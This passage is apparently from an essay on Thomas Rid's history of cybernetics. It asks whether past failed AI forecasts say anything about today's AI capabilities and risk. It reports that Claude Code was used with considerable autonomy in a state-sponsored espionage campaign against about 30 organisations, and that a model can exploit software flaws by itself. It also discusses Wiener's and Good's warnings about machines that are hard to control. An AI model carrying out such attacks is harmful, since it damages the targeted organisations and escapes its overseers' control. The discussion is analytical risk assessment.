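The Doppelganger files end in August 2024, and AI models have improved enormously since. Later evidence mostly supports Rid on the quality of the content, but less clearly on the amount. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, found that operators were producing more content, and faster, but that its quality remained low. When generative AI became widely available, researchers had expected more sophisticated operations that would deceive people, especially around elections. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro was more dismissive in a talk in October 2025. According to CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), he said that people often overstate the impact of these campaigns and that there was little evidence of language models amplifying propaganda.

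The increase in volume is still a change from the workers filing screenshots by hand. If few people read the extra material, it may not matter much to the public. But Rid's loop does not depend on readers. A contractor with ten times as many posts has more to put in its reports to the client, and researchers have more to find. (Rid has not made this argument himself, though it follows from his.)

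Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported a more worried view among researchers, who said that believable, hard-to-detect disinformation was on the rise and that only new technology and hiring in the private sector could counter it. They described a danger but did not measure its effect. But Axios also reported that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that shared information with companies about foreign operations. In 2024 Rid had said that aggressive federal agencies were one reason the United States was a harder target than in 2016. Now that part of that defence is gone, his warning against complacency matters more than it did when he gave it.

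### Consciousness, hacking and superintelligence

In April 2025 Rid joined a computer-security podcast for a long discussion of whether AI systems could be conscious. The discussion also covered anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as intentions or feelings to nonhuman things. The show notes, Three Buddy Problem's *Thomas Rid joins the show* (2025), link to work by the AI company Anthropic on the welfare of its models and to a paper on the same subject by the philosopher David Chalmers. They list the topics but not Rid's views on them.

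His 2016 remark about projecting hopes and fears into machines does not fill this gap, because it was about exaggerated expectations rather than whether a machine could feel anything. Someone who said that might well be suspicious of talk about conscious chatbots, but he might also have found the question more serious than he expected, as he did with cybernetics.

Rid seems to have said nothing publicly about several of the largest questions about AI, including superintelligence, the wider debate over AI risk, and Claude Mythos, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. The closest he has come to discussing AI-run hacking is an aside to Jurecic in October 2024, when he said he would expect hackers, like propagandists, to use AI to work faster. He was talking about people using a tool, so it is unclear what he would think of a system that carried out an attack by itself. His silence on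 these subjects is not evidence of doubt or of a change of mind.

Rid has qualified his scepticism about threats more than his scepticism about AI. He now considers complacency as dangerous as hype, and he accepts that fear can turn a feeble operation into a real problem. His only concession about AI is that many people, apparently including him, find it "sometimes helpful and sometimes not so helpful" in their work. He does not seem to have repeated or withdrawn his comparison with cybernetics since ChatGPT appeared. When he made it in 2016, he blamed exaggeration on people seeing a new technology in low resolution. He has not said publicly how clearly he thinks people see today's AI.

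## Does the history of failed promises tell us anything about AI capabilities and AI risk?

Rid does not spell out what his history implies about today's AI. He comes close to concluding that present forecasts of thinking machines may deserve less trust because past ones failed. He does not argue, in his interview with Lavinder or in the podcast remarks from 2016, that beliefs about superintelligence may be false because they descend from an old myth, and it would be a mistake to attribute that conclusion to him.

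### Do past failures justify a discount?

Suppose a company announces that its next AI system will do something impressive within three years, and that only one in ten announcements of this kind came true in the past. Without any other information, it would be sensible to give the new one a 10% chance. (These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable count.)

Then the company publishes a test result that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. To combine the record with the result, we can convert the 10% chance to odds of 1 to 9 and multiply by ten. That gives 10 to 9, or 10 chances in 19, which is about 53%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the figure to about 92%. But a polished demonstration that is only twice as likely if the claim is true would raise the original 10% to just 18%. A poor record is therefore a good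 reason to ask for strong evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring that evidence.

Deciding where the 10% should come from is harder than the arithmetic, because someone has to choose which old forecasts to count. A history of broken promises is more likely to include Alice Mary Hilton's flying chickens than quieter predictions that came true. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) mentioned that some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, though he declined to make such a prediction himself. Belle, a chess computer from Bell Labs, earned a master's rating in 1983, within the period his friends gave.

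Rid saw the opposite bias. In The Strategy Bridge, Venable quotes his remark that people tend to see "foresight over failure", which seems to mean that they remember the predictions that worked. Both biases are probably real. Ballatore and Natale also warn against drawing too sharp a line between success and failure, which makes it hard to count either. The early payroll computers, for example, count as a failure or a success depending on which promise one checks.

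The old forecasts were most clearly wrong about timing. If the imagined technology tends to arrive late, as Venable takes Rid to say, a claim that something will happen by 2028 deserves more skepticism than a claim that it will happen eventually.

Past disappointments don't recur on a schedule either. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, examined the two "AI winters" of the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Galanos thinks the word "winter" misleadingly suggests that another must follow, because AI is a bundle of applications that people kept improving even when money was short. But Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, many of whom admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. Their admission is a better reason to discount AI promises than a count of past failures, because the need for funding still inflates those promises.

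Rid's own version of the argument is mild. The exaggeration he described to Lavinder is some reason to discount claims about a new technology, but he did not say by how much or what evidence would overcome the discount. He also thought that the same early phase has the most impact, so he could hardly dismiss a new technology because people were excited about it.

### Is an idea false because it began as a myth?

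The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is a very poor reason to believe that benzene is a ring, but chemists have shown by other means that it is.

A belief's origins do matter when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence must be coming because so many clever people expect it. If most of them got the idea from the same few novels and films, they would expect it whether or not it was coming, so their agreement would be very weak evidence. In the terms of the worked example, it would multiply the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged. Learning where a belief came from can remove a reason for holding it, but it isn't a reason to believe the opposite.

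Origins can also explain why people picture a danger the way they do. Kirschenbaum notes that Rid's English title comes from the third *Terminator* film, and Rid's history explains well why so many people imagine dangerous AI as a robot with a gun. If the real danger is unseen software, that picture is a poor one, but this doesn't make the danger any smaller.

The comforting beliefs also have origins, and explaining those origins doesn't prove the beliefs wrong either. In 1960 Wiener complained that the man in the street assumed that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put in, and therefore that people would always be able to control what they had built. He thought this attitude came from an imperfect understanding of modern machines and had led many people to scoff at the danger.

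According to The Christian Science Monitor, Rid holds that people need to understand where the ideas behind AI came from to understand its capabilities and limits. This is reasonable advice about concepts, since someone who knows that "the brain is a machine" began as a working assumption will be slower to treat it as a discovery. It is less convincing about limits, because finding out whether a system can write a working program requires asking it to write one.

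### Two warnings from the cybernetic age

If coming from cybernetic myth made a claim worthless, we would have to dismiss Wiener's own warning. Magazines presented him as a prophet, and he illustrated his 1960 article with fairy tales. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the spell to stop it. In another, a couple wish on a monkey's paw for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

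Wiener's argument starts from machines that learn and doesn't depend on magic. He explained that a draughts program gives numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. Between games, it adjusts the weights to fit the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. People might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished.

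Wiener then argued that because human control works by feedback, an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he no longer gets signals from them about where his limbs are. If people can't interfere once a fast machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

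His examples were fairly ordinary. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while losing the country, if the games' rules for victory didn't match what the country wanted.

Wiener's warning depends on two conditions, a badly chosen goal and a process too fast or too irrevocable to correct. If a factory is making too many bottles, an owner who visits his warehouse will notice and can stop it. Wiener showed that the two conditions are dangerous together, but he didn't show how often they would occur together, and he gave no date. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2019), in *Possible Minds*, called Wiener's popular book of 1950 both remarkably prescient and remarkably wrong. Given this mixed record, it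 makes more sense to check each of his arguments than to accept or reject them all.

I. J. Good made a shorter and more ambitious argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vinge quotes Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

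Good's definition implies that the machine could design better machines, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. A machine could be a better engineer than any human and still find that each improvement took longer than the last, or that it had to wait for experiments, chips and electricity. The definition also doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century, and Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* records that forecast as a failure. He also believed that designers would first need to understand more about the brain or human thought, whereas today's language models owe much more to training on enormous amounts of text. These mistakes count against Good as a forecaster, but they don't help settle what a machine that could design better machines would do.

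### What AI systems can do now

The recent record of AI forecasts is very different from the one in Rid's book. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

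Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

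Todd traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He also failed to see that, on the curve that scores on these tests tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A reader of Rid might make the first mistake on principle, since it comes from expecting a burst of progress to fade.

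AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to point the other way. The project grades the loudest public predictions, and by August 2026 four of the five it had settled were misses. They included Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that hospitals would soon not need radiologists and Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and choosing the loudest predictions favours the boldest. But the result fits Todd's finding that the main group that was too optimistic was company leaders. He reckons that someone who heard "six months" from them and assumed six to 18 would have done well, which is a real but small discount.

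The new abilities have caused the most alarm in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the model stands out because it can also exploit such flaws by itself, perhaps within minutes or hours of finding them. Anthropic gave access to only about 50 partners so that they could repair their systems first.

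A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so Rid's readers would be right to want an outside assessment. The British government's AI institute tested the model independently and judged it a "step up" from other leading systems.

Once somebody has properly tested a system, the history of failed promises is little help in judging its present abilities. Sceptics can fairly reply that benchmark results may not carry over to a real job, and that a system may do brilliantly on problems with checkable answers and badly elsewhere. But sceptical verdicts also go out of date. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 a bot was leading a major forecasting tournament and AI agents held five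 of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks the machines are close to competing with the best humans.

### How much harm they do

Ability alone doesn't cause harm, because someone still has to want to attack, choose a target, get past the defences and do damage once inside. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of known vulnerabilities, according to Just Security.

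The espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025 is a good example of the gap, because "the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign" sounds a good deal worse than what happened. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had Claude Code, the company's programming agent, attack about 30 organisations with considerable autonomy. They used fairly unsophisticated tools and broke into only a handful. That may be enough for a spy, though, and it is little evidence of what the same hackers could do with a model like Mythos.

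Rid's history has a close parallel. In the late 1990s John Hamre, the American deputy defence secretary, warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". The major intrusion of 1998, known as Moonlight Maze, was serious, but it turned out to be espionage. Kirschenbaum recounts that the intruders stole enough documents, by one estimate, to make a stack as high as the Washington Monument.

The historical argument is strongest here. Forecasters of disaster have repeatedly left out the steps between a powerful tool and a large harm, and they show no sign of stopping. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, Klippenstein (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats, which is close to what Rid said about cyber attacks in 2011. AI has also had no large effects on output or employment so far, as Todd, who was wrong about so much else, expected.

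Lawson (2026) extends the argument in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, claiming that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s and that officials are repeating the error with AI. Alarm about one danger can draw a government's attention away from another, but this can happen whether the warning is true or false.

People who worry about AI can reasonably reply that the 5 or 6 per cent may not last if a model can exploit a vulnerability in minutes. That work has always taken skilled people a lot of time, which is one reason attackers left most vulnerabilities alone. Defenders can use the same models, but many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix that already exists, and schools and hospitals are often slower than the companies that got Mythos first.

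### Whether superintelligence is near

The cybernetic forecasts most resemble predictions that name a year for superintelligence, so their record should give us some reason to doubt such predictions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Musk's date passed more recently. Anyone who makes a prediction of this kind should expect people to bring up these missed dates.

But the long record of premature predictions now has to be weighed against a short record of forecasters expecting progress later than it came. Todd notes that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress that many readers took for science fiction. The short record covers only eighteen months, and none of the forecasts he scored was about superintelligence itself. But unlike Good's forecast, they were about the systems that people are actually building.

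A sceptic can say that no one has yet observed Good's intelligence explosion, and that the people most confident of an early date have usually been wrong. Those who worry reply that the researchers who said 2054 were also experts, and were wrong by 28 years in the other direction. They can add that someone who gives superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving within five years may still want to prepare, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The past failures are a reason to distrust precise dates, including distant ones.

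### Whether it would be dangerous

We can learn almost nothing about AI risk from this history. Nobody built the ultraintelligent machine that Good expected, so nobody found out whether it would be docile. The failure of forecasts about when such a machine would arrive doesn't show that warnings about its danger were wrong.

Sceptics do better when they argue about what kind of thing AI is, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and they think that utopian and dystopian visions both wrongly treat AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, people will have time to notice mistakes and correct them, and a failure like the one at Wiener's bottle factory will remain a problem only for the factory's owner.

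People who worry about AI risk can answer with Wiener's own account of when machines would cause trouble. He thought it would happen when people and machines worked on different time scales, and a model that can attack a flaw in minutes while its victims take months to repair it is an early case of that. It is only a partial case, because Wiener's deeper worry was about machines that serve the wrong purpose without anyone intending it, and hackers who used such a model would be giving it exactly the purpose they wanted. He compared a machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both intelligent and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Whether that holds for machines depends on how people train them and what they can verify afterwards, so the failure to build the robots promised in the 1950s can't settle it.
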